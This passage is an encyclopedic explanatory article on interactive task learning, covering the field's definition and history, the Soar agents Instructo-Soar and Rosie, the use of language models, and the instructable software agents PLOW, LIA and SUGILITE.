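# Interactive task learning: teaching AI systems new tasks through instruction

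## What is interactive task learning?

Interactive task learning (ITL) is a field of artificial intelligence and cognitive science that studies how agents learn new tasks from a person. An agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. The instructor explains the task in ordinary language, may demonstrate part of it, and answers questions and corrects mistakes as the agent attempts it. For example, an office worker might teach a software assistant to turn receipts into an expense report. Researchers hope ITL will let people who cannot program teach their machines new tasks when the need arises, much as they would teach a colleague.

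In interactive task learning, an agent tries to learn the definition of a task through natural interaction with an instructor, and not only how to perform the task better. This standard definition comes from *Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017).

### Learning what the task is

A game or puzzle has a setting (such as a board), objects (pieces or cards), legal actions, states in which the player has lost, and a goal. An assembly job has tools, component parts, physical actions and constraints on the finished product. In most machine learning research, a programmer defines all of this in advance, and the machine learns to do the task well. In ITL, the agent starts without that knowledge and has to build a representation of the task that is good enough to attempt it before practice can improve the result.

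Laird and colleagues use chess to show how much of a task an agent can leave unlearned. An agent playing on a physical board must set up the game, work out which moves are legal, know when it may castle, and notice when the game has ended in a win, a loss or a draw. A computer simulation might instead list the legal moves at each turn, update the board and detect the end of the game. An agent using it could play legally by choosing moves at random, and with practice it might even play well. But it would never acquire a complete account of chess that it could pass on to a person, because the simulation enforces the rules. So a good score doesn't settle whether an agent has learned a task, since that also depends on how much of the task the software handled.

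The distinction between what a task is and how to do it is clear in games, where a beginner can know every rule of chess without knowing any strategy. It is less clear in cooking, where the steps are a large part of what the dish is. In *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, a chapter of the book that followed the article, Laird, Mohan and colleagues address this by separating different ways of formulating a task.

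In a "problem space" formulation, the instructor describes the starting situation, the goal, the available actions and what is forbidden, and the agent searches for a path to the goal. This works even when the instructor doesn't know the solution. In a procedure formulation, the instructor supplies the steps. Most people could follow a recipe for a four-layer key lime cake, for example, but few could find it by searching through everything one can do in a kitchen. However, the agent doesn't know why it performs each step, so a small variation in the task, an interruption or a mistake can make it fail. Some tasks also need a quantity to maximise or minimise, as when a travelling salesman must visit every city by the shortest route.

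### How the field took shape

ITL began in May 2014, when eleven researchers met for a two-day workshop in Ann Arbor, Michigan, supported by $13,510 from the US National Science Foundation. According to the award text on Grantome, a database of research grants, the subject was originally called "taskability", meaning a system's ability to take a high-level instruction and break it down into a plan of sensing, reasoning and action. At the time, people could direct agents through low-level commands specific to each design, or through a special language that was shorthand for them. The attendees agreed to rename the subject "interactive task learning". All eleven later co-wrote the 2017 article with Shiwali Mohan and James Kirk.

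A larger group of researchers from robotics, computer science, cognitive modelling and developmental psychology met for a week in Frankfurt in May 2017 at the Strüngmann Forum, a foundation-funded series of interdisciplinary meetings. Gluck and Laird (2019) edited the resulting book for MIT Press, also titled *Interactive Task Learning*. In their opening chapter, they called for future agents that learn at the pace of a human conversation, persist in learning over long periods in a changing world, and take the initiative to help, which they called partnering. They also acknowledged a basic gap in the research programme, which aimed to build machines that understand instructions but had no agreed account of what understanding is or how to test for it.

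The contributors also did not fully agree on what ITL is. *Framing the Problem of Interactive Task Learning*, by Mitchell, Garrod and colleagues, proposed a broad working definition in which an agent *A* improves its performance *P* on a task *T* through experience *E*, a series of sensing, acting and communicating interactions between *A*, its world and other agents in that world. This includes improving at a task the agent already knows, which the 2017 article had treated as the more familiar problem. *Task Instruction*, by Shah, Gluck and colleagues, also allowed the teacher to be a machine.

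Wray, Taatgen and colleagues, in *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, report that some of their group rejected the broad definition and wanted to require that the instructor be trying to speed up the agent's learning. They describe a task as something with a goal and several steps that takes minutes to hours and that a person can explain or show. Surfing counts as a task, but daydreaming doesn't because it has no goal, and earning a degree doesn't because it takes too long. They also exclude from ITL any learning with little back-and-forth, such as from a single instruction or an instructional video, and learning from the environment alone, as when DeepMind's system taught itself to play Atari video games. By that standard, a program that reads a manual and never asks a question is not doing ITL, however well it performs afterwards. Many current software agents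 work from written instructions in roughly this way, so they are borderline cases under the field's own definition.

### Eight desiderata

Laird and colleagues listed eight properties of an ideal ITL agent, which they called desiderata. Three concern learning, two concern performance and three concern the interaction. No existing system had all eight, and the researchers did not expect an agent for one narrow domain to need them all.

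Learning should be general, effective and efficient. To be general, it must cover different kinds of task. Many tasks have an end state as their goal, but others require keeping something within limits (flying a plane, patrolling a building), and some have goals internal to the agent, such as learning the map of a building or a person's likes and dislikes. To learn effectively, the agent must interpret an instruction using what it already knows and ground it, which means linking the words to objects, states and actions in its environment. It must then generalise from the examples and remember the result. Efficiency matters because the agent has little to learn from and the instructor has limited patience. The agent should avoid questions with obvious answers and be able to use new knowledge at once. The authors thought that even a few seconds of processing could disrupt the exchange, and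 they wanted learning to stay fast as the agent's knowledge grows.

An agent should perform a learned task effectively and efficiently. To perform it effectively, the agent must turn the instruction into a procedure it can execute, which is called operationalisation. It has to recognise when the task is appropriate, which actions suit the current situation, which constraints apply, and whether it has succeeded or failed. It should also manage several tasks, interrupting one for something more urgent and resuming it later. Eventually, it should perform the task nearly as efficiently as a version hand-written by a programmer for the same underlying system.

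The remaining requirements are that interaction be effective, accessible and efficient for the instructor. Each side must understand what the other means, and the agent should cope with imperfect teaching, for instance by simulating an instruction before relying on it, or by trying it out and letting the instructor correct the result. Accessibility means that an untrained person can teach by talking, gesturing or sketching, without knowing how the agent works internally, and can still form an accurate picture of what the agent knows. Teaching the agent should also take about as few words as teaching a person.

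People need so few words because they share what linguists call common ground. Mitchell and colleagues define a fact as common ground between two agents only if each knows it and knows that the other knows it. For example, two people may both know that one of two parked cars is electric, but if neither realises that the other knows, they will refer to it by colour or model rather than as "the electric car". An instructor who misjudges what the agent knows will either say more than necessary or leave out something the agent needs.

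The ITL systems of 2017 only partly met these ideals. They could learn multiple tasks, but they often did not match the efficiency or final performance of hand-written programs, and they were harder to teach than their developers wanted. An agent that can learn anything can also learn harmful things, and researchers expected some people to try to teach it such things.

### What the human supplies

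The established ways of getting a machine to do something new require different things from the human. The comparison below draws on the 2017 article and on the chapter by Laird, Mohan and colleagues.

| Approach | What the human supplies | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Detailed instructions in a formal language | The whole procedure, for every new task |
| Training on labelled data | The right answer for each of a set of examples | Usually a large data set, prepared in advance |
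| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for good and bad actions, live or through a formula | One signal at a time, over long practice |
| Learning from demonstration | Performances of the task | Sometimes one, often many |
| Interactive task learning | Goals, rules, definitions, steps, examples and answers to questions | A few items, each chosen for this agent and this task |

Programming gives the best performance but requires the most skilled labour. IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, took a team of experts about a person-century of work, according to Laird and colleagues, and its learning and reasoning processes were specific to that problem. With labelled data, people mark examples instead of writing rules, but someone must still decide beforehand which categories the machine will learn.

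Teaching with rewards takes less skill, because a person only has to judge each action as good or bad. The computer game *Black and White* let players train a character this way, but the process was awkward. The player had to wait until the character did the relevant thing and then respond immediately, because the character would connect a slightly late reward with some other action. A reward also carries little information. It can mark a move as bad without showing which rule the move broke, and it usually teaches behaviour for a single task.

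Demonstrations are richer, since they contain the actions themselves. But if the agent only records and replays them, a change in the starting situation can make them useless. Inferring the purpose of the movements is hard, and correct performances reveal little about what the rules forbid. Someone who watched only legal games of noughts and crosses would have to guess whether a player may ever write over an opponent's mark.

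ITL can also use demonstration and reward, but it lets the human state a goal, rule or exception directly. Small amounts of data suffice because each item is relevant and, the researchers assume, correct. Laird and colleagues explicitly assume that the instructor knows the task and means well, and their agent Rosie treated every instruction as true. This assumption is important because an agent that learns from one sentence has no other data to offset a mistake in it, whereas a few wrong labels in a large data set may do little damage among thousands of correct ones.

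### Forerunners

People have wanted to instruct computers in language for nearly as long as artificial intelligence has existed. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, whose behaviour people would improve by telling it about its situation and what they wanted. He assumed that a program can learn only what somebody could also have told it. He noticed that programmers give computers a series of commands, whereas people instruct each other mostly by describing the situation, with a few commands. Commands run faster and require no prior knowledge. Descriptions let the learner use what it already knows, their order matters less, and the instructor needs to know less about the learner's current state. This distinction is close to the later one between steps and problem spaces. However, the Advice Taker was a proposal, and Laird and colleagues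 add that it concerned advice about known tasks.

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, controlled a simulated robot arm above a table of coloured blocks and conversed through a keyboard, as the web page *SHRDLU the Robot* describes. Winograd could define new composite objects for it, such as a "steeple" made of two cubes and a pyramid, but he could not teach it a new task.

Laird and colleagues consider Understand, a 1970s project by Herbert Simon and John Hayes, the first attempt at task learning proper. Understand was meant to extract a puzzle's actions and goals from its written description. The puzzles were disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs under fixed rules. In some versions, monsters pass globes to one another. Understand did not interact with anyone. Simon and Hayes simulated much of the translation from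 language by hand, and they never applied the program to other problems. A few years later, Jack Mostow's program BAR converted advice about the card game Hearts, such as avoiding tricks that contain hearts, into a form that a problem solver could use in play. The advice was already in logical notation, so BAR did not have to process English.

The Instructable Production System, which began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1975, came closest to the later idea of ITL. A production system is a set of if-then rules that act whenever their conditions match the contents of a shared memory. Because these rules are small and fairly independent, they seemed well suited to knowledge that arrives one sentence at a time. *Problems in Building an Instructable Production System* (Rychener, Forgy and colleagues, 1977) describes a starting kernel of about 200 rules that could process a restricted form of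 English, turn it into new rules and carry out basic actions. The researchers planned to grow this kernel, by instruction alone, into a generally intelligent problem solver with several thousand rules.

The system's training took place in a simulated workshop with raw materials, machines and orders to fill. Once it knew the basic job, the researchers planned to test whether it could adjust to spoiled materials, machine errors and last-minute changes. Rychener and Newell (1977), in *An Instructable Production System*, set conditions for the teaching. The instructor could watch what the system did but could not look inside it. The two communicated only in a language resembling English, and either could interrupt. Instruction could be about anything, including how to learn, and whatever the system learned was to accumulate. People who teach a chatbot today work under much the same conditions,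 except that what the chatbot learns does not accumulate.

The project failed. In 1977 the system could perform only simple manipulations of its workshop, and the instructor had to teach it a number of these before any complex task was possible. Laird and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the lack of a general way to represent tasks. The researchers could easily add a single rule, but they had no general scheme for how the rules should fit together. Instructo-Soar in the 1990s, and later Rosie, did learn new tasks from sentences, but only in small domains and in restricted English.

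### Language models and the view from 2017

Laird and colleagues wrote in 2017 that deep learning and reinforcement learning were not the core methods for ITL. Deep learning adjusts the numerical weights of a large neural network over many examples. An ITL agent has to learn something from every exchange immediately, and its way of interpreting instructions cannot depend on the task, because it doesn't know the task yet. Laird and colleagues did allow that practice over more data could tune what the agent had learned. In the later chapter, Laird, Mohan and colleagues found another use for statistical methods in teaching an agent to recognise colours and shapes before anyone taught it a task. They also judged unrestricted natural language to be beyond the state of the art.

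Language models have made that last judgement out of date. A language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next and, with further training, to follow instructions. On its own it only produces output such as text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, manages the text in its input (its context) and runs the actions it chooses, such as opening a file or filling in a web form. When a user describes a new task, the model can often attempt it straight away by using the instructions and examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Because this doesn't change the model's weights, the model can use what it was taught only while the text remains in its input, unless the harness saves the text and supplies it again.

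The 2017 argument was therefore half right. Collecting a million examples is not a practical way to teach an assistant a task that someone needs done this afternoon. But deep learning, done in advance on other material, supplied what earlier systems lacked, which was a broad command of language and the background knowledge to make sense of a new instruction. ITL researchers took up this approach. The bibliography of *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) includes a paper by Kirk, Laird and two colleagues on extracting knowledge from language models for robotic task learning. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) cites a system called VAL as a prominent example of ITL. VAL combines language models with symbolic methods to build editable, hierarchical procedures from a conversation.

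A model can understand instructions well and still have trouble learning from an instructor. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, found that leading models struggled to use a teacher's corrections on hard reasoning problems. They then turned problems with checkable answers into multi-turn lessons, in which the teacher had information that the model lacked, and trained models on them. The trained models became much better at learning from feedback, and training on mathematics carried over to coding, puzzles and maze navigation. All of these problems have a known right answer, so the result shows how well a model responds to correction, but only indirectly whether it can learn a new task from a person.

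## How did early instructable agents turn sentences into procedures?

The most developed approach came from John Laird's group at the University of Michigan, which built the agents Instructo-Soar in the 1990s and Rosie from 2012. Both carry out each instruction as it arrives, ask about anything they cannot interpret or do, and then work out why the steps reached the goal. This explanation lets them generalize a lesson about one red block into a procedure for picking things up.

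### Memories, impasses and chunking

Both agents run on Soar, a cognitive architecture whose memories, decision cycle and learning mechanism stay the same for every task. Soar uses if-then rules and, unlike the Instructable Production System, has a general scheme for fitting them together. It treats every task as a problem space, which the agent moves through by applying operators (physical or mental actions). Rules propose, compare and carry out these operators. A new rule only needs to specify when an operator is a good choice, so the agent can add it without rewriting the others.

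*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2012) describes the memories that Rosie uses. Working memory holds the current situation, including the agent's perceptions and goals. Procedural memory holds the rules. Semantic memory holds facts, such as which perceived colour the word "red" refers to, and episodic memory records past situations that the agent can look up later.

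When Soar's rules don't settle which operator to apply, or how to apply it, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to resolve the impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of such mechanisms, lists this among the features that distinguish Soar from other architectures. An instructable agent can also use impasses to find out what to ask. It doesn't need a list of everything it might not know, because it gets stuck exactly where knowledge is missing.

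Soar learns from an impasse by chunking. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces which facts in working memory the result depended on. It then writes a new rule with those facts as conditions and the result as the action. The next time the conditions hold, the rule fires and the impasse doesn't occur. The rule leaves out facts that the reasoning didn't use, so it can apply to situations the agent has never seen. But because chunking only compiles reasoning that has already taken place, any mistake in that reasoning carries over into the rule.

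### Learning to pick up a block

In *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, Huffman and Laird (1995) taught Instructo-Soar in a simulated room with tables, buttons, blocks and an electromagnet. The simulated robot could already drive to a table, open and close its hand, and move its arm, but it had no procedure for picking anything up.

When the agent is told to pick up the red block, it parses the sentence and finds the block in the room, but it has no operator that matches "pick up". It creates a new one with a single slot for the object and asks how to perform it. The instructor tells it to move to the yellow table and then to move its arm above the block. The agent gets stuck again because its arm is down and it can only do this second step with the arm raised. The instructor tells it to move up, and the original lesson resumes. The remaining steps are to move down, close the hand and move up.

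The instructor can therefore skip steps, or use a command the agent has never heard, and explain only where the agent gets stuck. Huffman and Laird calculated that this flexibility allows more than 100 different sequences of instructions for teaching a procedure of six primitive actions.

At this stage, the agent doesn't know what "picking up" is supposed to achieve, so it can't explain why any of the steps matter and memorises them by rote. When the instructor says the operator is finished, the agent guesses that the goal is everything that has changed since the command: the robot is at a table, it is holding the block, and the block and gripper are in the air. It shows this list to the instructor, who can remove the part about the table.

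The agent can now explain the steps by recalling the original situation, simulating each step internally and checking that the sequence ends in the goal. Chunking turns the successful simulation into one rule per step. The rule for "move to the yellow table" leaves out the colour but adds three conditions the instructor never mentioned: the object must be on that table, it must be small enough to grasp, and the gripper must be open. With these rules the agent can pick up a green block as well. It can also start partway through or react when something unexpected happens, because each rule depends on the current state, not a position in a list.

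All this requires the agent to understand its own actions beforehand. Huffman and Laird tested what happens without that knowledge by deleting facts from the agent, such as the fact that closing the hand around a block means holding it. The simulation then never reached the goal, so the agent used heuristics to guess which conditions mattered. The rule it learned was too narrow because it covered only blocks, and too broad because it included blocks too big to grasp.

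The agent also learned a more general rule when the instructor gave a reason. When the instructor forbade it to grasp green blocks and declined to say why, it learned to avoid grasping green blocks. When the instructor added that green blocks were explosive, it learned to avoid grasping anything explosive, because it already knew that touching explosives was dangerous. If it later heard that blue blocks were explosive, it avoided those too.

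Huffman and Laird counted 18 such capabilities. By their own assessment, Instructo-Soar fully or partly met seven of the eleven requirements they had set for a flexible student. It missed some important ones, since the instructor could not interrupt it and it could not recover from incorrect knowledge.

### Asking for the goal first

Rosie controlled a robot arm over a table of foam blocks, with areas that stood for places such as a pantry and a stove. *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2016) describes what Rosie saves when an instructor tells it to store a blue cylinder. It first saves the form of the command, the verb "store" with a slot for an object. It has no goal for this verb, so it asks for one. The instructor replies that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry closed, and Rosie saves these as two conditions.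 Because the command mentioned the cylinder but not the pantry, Rosie replaces the cylinder with a slot that any object can fill and keeps the pantry fixed.

Rosie then asks what to do, and adds each action it is told (open the pantry, move the cylinder there, close the pantry) to the set of operators relevant to storing. If it doesn't know how to move something, it learns that first. Once it reaches the goal, it replays the episode from memory and explains it much as Instructo-Soar did. *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014) gives one of the resulting rules: if the agent is storing an object, the object is in the pantry, and the pantry is open, then close the pantry.

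Because Rosie asks for the goal at the start, it can search for a solution by itself and ask for help only when the search fails. Mohan and Laird varied how many steps ahead Rosie could look while learning to store an object. With no look-ahead, it needed the instructor for every action. With four steps, it found the whole solution without help but used much more computation.

Mohan and Laird taught Rosie seven tasks, including stacking, cooking and serving, and it generalised quickly. "Place" could take 128 combinations of object, relation and location, but after six attempts Rosie needed only one interaction per attempt. Mohan and Laird also report an advance over Instructo-Soar, which they say needed *n* executions to learn a task of *n* steps. That is true of only one of Instructo-Soar's two settings. In the other, it generalised the whole procedure after a single execution, but the robot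 stood idle for about 11 seconds while it did so.

The rule about slots and constants was a shortcut that could fail. For example, eggs and rice belong in different places, but Rosie had no way to learn that where to store something depends on what kind of thing it is.

### A full lesson: the Tower of Hanoi

In *Learning Hierarchical Compositional Task Definitions through Online Situated Interactive Language Instruction*, Kirk (2019) extended Rosie from tasks that are mostly a series of steps, such as storing a cylinder, to puzzles, which are defined by their rules and goal. His version of the Tower of Hanoi uses three blocks of different sizes in place of disks, and locations on the table in place of pegs. Before the lesson, Rosie can recognise blocks, locations, sizes and relations such as "on" and "below", compare numbers, and move a block, but it has no knowledge of the puzzle.

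The instructor names the puzzle and arranges the blocks in their starting position. Rosie turns what it perceives into a list of statements, such as "block A is small" and "A is on B". It then asks for the actions, goals and failure conditions.

The instructor describes the only legal move: "You can move a clear block onto a clear object", provided the object is larger than the block. Rosie converts this into a set of tests and applies them to the blocks in front of it. Nothing matches "clear", so it puts the move aside and asks what the word means here. It learns the definition, returns to the move, cannot match "larger than" and asks again. It reports that it has learned the action only when both terms work. Finally, the instructor describes the goal and arranges the blocks to show it.

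| What the instructor teaches | What Rosie stores |
|---|---|
| The name of the puzzle | An entry to which it attaches the puzzle's actions, goals and failure conditions |
| The legal move | If *x* is a block, *x* is clear, *y* is clear and *y* is larger than *x*, then moving *x* onto *y* is allowed |
| "Clear": a location that is not below an object | *x* is clear if *x* is not below any object |
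| "Larger than": a comparison of volumes | *x* is larger than *y* if the volume of *x* is more than the volume of *y* |
| The goal | A small block is on a medium block, which is on a large block, which is on the leftmost location |

The instructor defined "clear" for locations, but Rosie dropped that restriction because its method keeps only the defining conditions, not the type of thing being defined. This helps in the Tower of Hanoi, where a block must also be clear before anyone can move it, so one definition covers both blocks and locations. But it can also cause errors. In Kirk's example, Rosie would conclude from "if a banana is yellow then it is ripe" that anything yellow is ripe.

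Rosie arranges the tests for each action or goal as a tree. It first tests single objects, such as whether something is a small block, and then tests relations between objects. It therefore checks whether one thing is on another only for the few objects that passed the earlier tests. The tree also lets Rosie replace one part, such as the meaning of "clear", without relearning the rest.

The first time Rosie interprets these trees, chunking produces three kinds of rules. Some evaluate a single test, such as looking up an object's volume. Others retrieve the stored tests for a term like "larger than" when needed, and the rest link the puzzle's name to its actions and goals. Rosie can then recognise legal moves and goals without looking up and interpreting the definitions. Kirk found that this was about 20 times faster on average across 17 games.

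To solve the puzzle, Rosie simulates every legal move, then every legal move after that, and so on until it reaches the goal. It can do this because it already knows what moving a block does. The instructor doesn't have to provide a strategy, but Rosie doesn't develop one either, so a puzzle with many possible moves can take it a long time.

### What the next game inherits

Most of what Rosie learns from the Tower of Hanoi is useful only in that game. In Kirk's experiments, knowing other games barely reduced the number of words needed to teach Rosie the Tower of Hanoi, and the main concept it shares with them is "clear". Rosie transfers much more between similar games. The Five Puzzle and the Eight Puzzle, in which the player slides tiles around a grid, share the sliding action and the terms "clear", "matched" and "adjacent to". Once Rosie knows one, teaching it the other takes very few words.

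Even reusing "clear" is difficult, because the word means different things in different games. In KenKen, a number puzzle, a clear square has nothing written in it. Suppose Rosie knows this meaning as well as the one about blocks, and then starts Frogs and Toads, in which pieces on a strip of squares swap sides. When the instructor says that a toad can move to a clear location, Rosie tries both meanings on the board. One gives two legal moves and the other gives one, so Rosie asks the instructor whether there are two actions or one. A one-word answer tells it which meaning is right. If both meanings give the same number of moves, Rosie compares the number of clear locations instead, and if that fails too, it asks the instructor to set up another example.

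This works only if Rosie notices the ambiguity, and Kirk describes a case in which it would not. Rosie has learned from Sudoku that a "filled" location is one that has a value, and its list of antonyms gives "clear" as the opposite of "filled". It then starts the Tower of Hanoi, where blocks have no values, so it treats every block as clear, including one at the bottom of a stack. Because this reading matches something on the table, Rosie accepts it without asking. In one of Kirk's experiments, an error of this kind led Rosie to learn the wrong rule from fewer words, which made the lesson look better.

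### Sixty games, taught by script

By 2019, Rosie could learn 60 games and puzzles, up from 11 in 2014. They included Sudoku, Othello, several kinds of solitaire and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Kirk reports that new games often required no changes to the program, which is good evidence that the method was not tailored to a few games.

He measured how much instruction the games needed by teaching them in thousands of random orders. In one of these experiments, Rosie learned 40 games in 1,000 different orders and got all of them right every time. Killer Sudoku, which adds sums to the usual rules, took 239 words to teach when it came first and less than a third of that when it came last. In the experiment with 17 games, Rosie took about 45 milliseconds on average to respond to a sentence, and its total processing time for any game was less than two seconds.

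A program, rather than a human teacher, generated each lesson from sentences that Kirk had written, and it left out every concept Rosie had already learned. The word counts therefore show how little instruction Rosie needs when the teacher knows exactly what it has already learned and never phrases anything badly. They don't show how many words an ordinary person would use, or whether that person would succeed. The experiments also used stored descriptions of each board, so Rosie could not misperceive a piece.

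### Two other approaches

Kirk compares Rosie with an agent that Hinrichs and Forbus built in 2014 on Companions, another cognitive architecture. The agent learned noughts and crosses and Hexapawn, a small game played with pawns, from sentences and sketches. The project's main aim was natural interaction, and sketching is a natural way to explain a board. The agent translated the lesson into Game Description Language, a formal language for game rules, and used an interpreter to play.

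Kirk objects that such languages require a complete description of one game at a time. In his view, they don't specify how an agent would ask for a missing rule or carry part of one game into another. He was comparing this approach with his own system, and he concedes that the result is easy for people to read. The two projects also had different priorities, so the difference between 2 games and 60 is weak evidence of which approach is better.

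DIARC, a robot architecture from Matthias Scheutz's group, took a third approach. In 2012 work by Cantrell, Scheutz and colleagues, a person taught a mobile robot an action by stating when it applies, what to do and what will be true afterwards. For example, when the robot is at a closed door, it pushes the door one metre and will then be in the room. The robot's planner could use the new action straight away. The agent doesn't need to explain anything to itself because the instructor supplies the conditions and effects, but the instructor has to think of all of them. Mohan and Laird wanted the agent to share that work, with the instructor showing correct behaviour and the agent deducing the conditions. Kirk adds that the robot could not learn new concepts such as "clear", or tasks with failure conditions.

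### Why it took an expert to teach them

Rosie used a parser that Laird wrote by hand for the project, which could handle a restricted form of English, including fairly long sentences with several clauses. Kirk acknowledges that a person could not teach Rosie without first learning which sentences it could handle. This falls well short of the field's standard that an untrained person should be able to teach by talking.

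The agents' questions were a second obstacle. The agents could detect when they were stuck, but helping them required understanding how they represented the world. If Rosie asks what "clear" means, most people would say something like "empty" or "free", but it needs a definition built from concepts it already has, such as not being below an object. In a river-crossing puzzle, one instructor had to define a person as a block that is not a boat. Instructo-Soar presented lists of conditions and asked whether they were right, so the instructor had to notice if one was missing.

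Other limits came from the method itself. Rosie could not learn rules about past events, such as which piece moved most recently. It slowed down when it had many objects and relations to check, which made chess a problem and led Kirk to teach Othello on a small board. It also had no general way to unlearn a wrong lesson.

### Asking a language model instead

Many of Rosie's questions had answers most adults would find obvious, such as what it means to store something. Training on text gives language models much of this knowledge, so Laird's colleagues began to use them as a second source of answers. In work first released in 2023 and published in 2024, Kirk, Wray, Lindes and Laird had the agent query a language model for task knowledge and analyse the replies before using them.

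The check matters because a language model has no information about which objects are in front of the robot or what the robot can do. A Soar agent has both kinds of information and can simulate an action before trying it. But Rosie's trouble with "clear" shows that an answer can fit the scene and still be wrong, so the check cannot entirely replace the instructor, who still has to say what they want when several answers would work.

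The group has since considered other uses for language models. A 2024 paper by Wray, Kirk and Laird, cited in *NL2GenSym* (2025), is about eliciting problem specifications from them, which Kirk's instructor had to spell out for the Tower of Hanoi. *NL2GenSym* is about using language models to turn natural language into Soar rules. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025), by Laird and co-authors, would add reasoning about one's own thinking to a general model of the mind that several architectures share. Rosie already did some of this when it worked out which piece of knowledge it lacked.

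*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), whose first author belongs to the same group, describes a design that would remove the need for restricted English. A language model translates the person's sentences into symbols for a Soar agent, and the agent's symbols back into sentences. VAL also uses a language model as its parser. The Soar agent still does the reasoning and planning, and learns step by step from the person, the language model and the physical world. In 2025 this was largely a plan, and the project had done little to connect a language model to that particular agent.

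## How can people teach software a procedure by talking and showing?

Instructo-Soar and Rosie generalised from one lesson by simulating their own actions. Assistants that work with ordinary websites and apps can rarely do this, because they lack a model of what happens when someone presses a button on, for example, an airline's booking page. Their designers relied on the user's words instead. A demonstration supplies the exact clicks and keystrokes, and what the user says about it helps to separate the task from the details of one example.

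### PLOW: a demonstration with commentary

Allen, Chambers and colleagues (2007) built PLOW, an agent that learns tasks in a web browser, such as finding hotels near an address. The user performs the task once and describes each step by voice or keyboard, much as they would for a colleague. Beside the browser, PLOW displays an English description of the procedure it has learned so far.

The commentary matters because a recording leaves out much of the procedure. If a step is "if A, do B, otherwise do C", the recording will show B or C but not the condition that determined which one was done. It also doesn't show whether a typed value is an example or a constant, where a loop begins and ends, or what the goal is. People often mention these things when they explain what they are doing.

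PLOW gets much of this information from small differences in wording. In the hotel lesson, it interprets the nouns as follows.

| What the user says | How PLOW interprets it | Main clue |
|---|---|---|
| "find hotels near an address" | "Hotels" is the output, a list | A plural with no article, after "find" |
| The same sentence | "An address" is an input that can change each time | The word "an", with no pointing at the screen |
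| "Put hotels here" | "Hotels" is a constant | The user types that same word |
| "Put the zip code here" | The zip code comes from the address | The word "the", and the knowledge that addresses have zip codes |

For each action, PLOW stores a rule for finding the right part of the page, not a mouse position. When the user says "Put the name here" and fills in a box on a bookseller's site, PLOW searches the page's underlying structure for a nearby label related to names. It finds "Author's name" and writes a rule that also works for other boxes, such as the one for the title. In one test, PLOW learned to find the "books" tab on a shop's website and then found other tabs 95% of the time at Barnes & Noble and 98% at Amazon.

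Teaching a loop requires more cooperation between the user and PLOW. The user highlights a list of search results, and PLOW splits it into items. The user then marks the name of one hotel, and PLOW extracts the names of all the others and shows them in a new column. If one is wrong, the user can see it immediately and give a second example. To continue onto further pages, the user points out the "next" button, and PLOW asks how many results to collect. It accepts answers such as "until the distance is greater than 2 miles", provided it has learned where to find the distance. The user also has to announce when a subtask begins and ends, which Allen and colleagues admit may not be completely natural.

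In August 2006, independent evaluators trained 16 people to use PLOW and three rival systems. One rival learned by silent observation, one used a graphical editor, and one had a query language that required knowledge of HTML. The participants then had a working day to teach any of ten tasks that PLOW's developers had not seen, using whichever systems they liked. Thirteen people chose PLOW at least once, while eight chose the next most popular system. Participants built 30 of their 55 procedures with PLOW, and these had the highest average score, 2.2 out of 4.

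The participants chose their own tasks and systems, so the scores are not a controlled comparison. Still, people who had trained on all four systems used PLOW for more than half of their procedures. They completed only 55 procedures in a day, about three per person, so none of the systems was easy to use. Allen and colleagues blame unreliable software and the difficulty of confirming what PLOW had understood.

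### LIA: email commands taught in text

*Instructable Intelligent Personal Agent* (Azaria, Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2016) describes LIA, an email agent that users command and teach through typed conversation, without demonstrations. LIA starts with 45 built-in functions, such as sending a message or creating a contact. When it can't interpret a command, it offers to learn the command and asks what to do first. It carries out each step as the user gives it, then asks for the next, until the user types "end".

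To teach "forward to Charlie", for example, the user tells LIA to create a new email, copy the subject and body of the current one, set the recipient to Charlie's address, and send it. LIA joins these steps into a small program, which at first works only for Charlie.

LIA then checks whether the meaning of any part of the command also appears in the program. "Charlie" does, because the program uses that contact to look up the address. LIA replaces Charlie with a variable and stores the result as a meaning of "forward", which now takes any contact. It adds this entry to its vocabulary, retrains its parser, and can then forward an email to Bob. The program refers to the current email rather than a particular message, so it also works for other emails. But the method can only generalise over things the user names in the command, so everything else in the program stays fixed.

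Azaria and colleagues recruited 123 people online and gave them 12 emails, each with a request to carry out. Teaching LIA was optional, but 46 of the 50 people who finished taught it commands and reused them. They saved an estimated 12 minutes each, or 39% of their time on the main task. The study had no comparison group that worked without teaching, and the estimate counts 14 seconds for every step in a taught command. In a sample conversation, one user gave LIA five steps in a single message, so the real saving may well have been smaller.

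The results for people who finished also overstate how well the system worked, because those whose commands failed were more likely to quit early. Programming experience correlated only weakly (0.1) with how much people gained from teaching. More worryingly, LIA sometimes did the wrong thing without detecting the error. Several times, a user typed "set a as b", meaning that *a* should take *b*'s value, and LIA changed *b* instead.

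LIA could not at first learn rules with an "if" in them, but *LIA*, by Labutov, Srivastava and Mitchell, describes a version that could learn reusable conditional procedures.

### SUGILITE: showing a phone what to do

Phone apps already exist for almost any task a user might want to automate. *SUGILITE* (2017) introduced an agent that learns from people using those apps. If a spoken command is new to the agent, the user performs the task on the screen while the agent records it. Automating a task this way can save many taps. Ordering a customised iced cappuccino in the Starbucks app took 14, according to *Demonstration + Natural Language* (Li, Mitchell and Myers, 2021).

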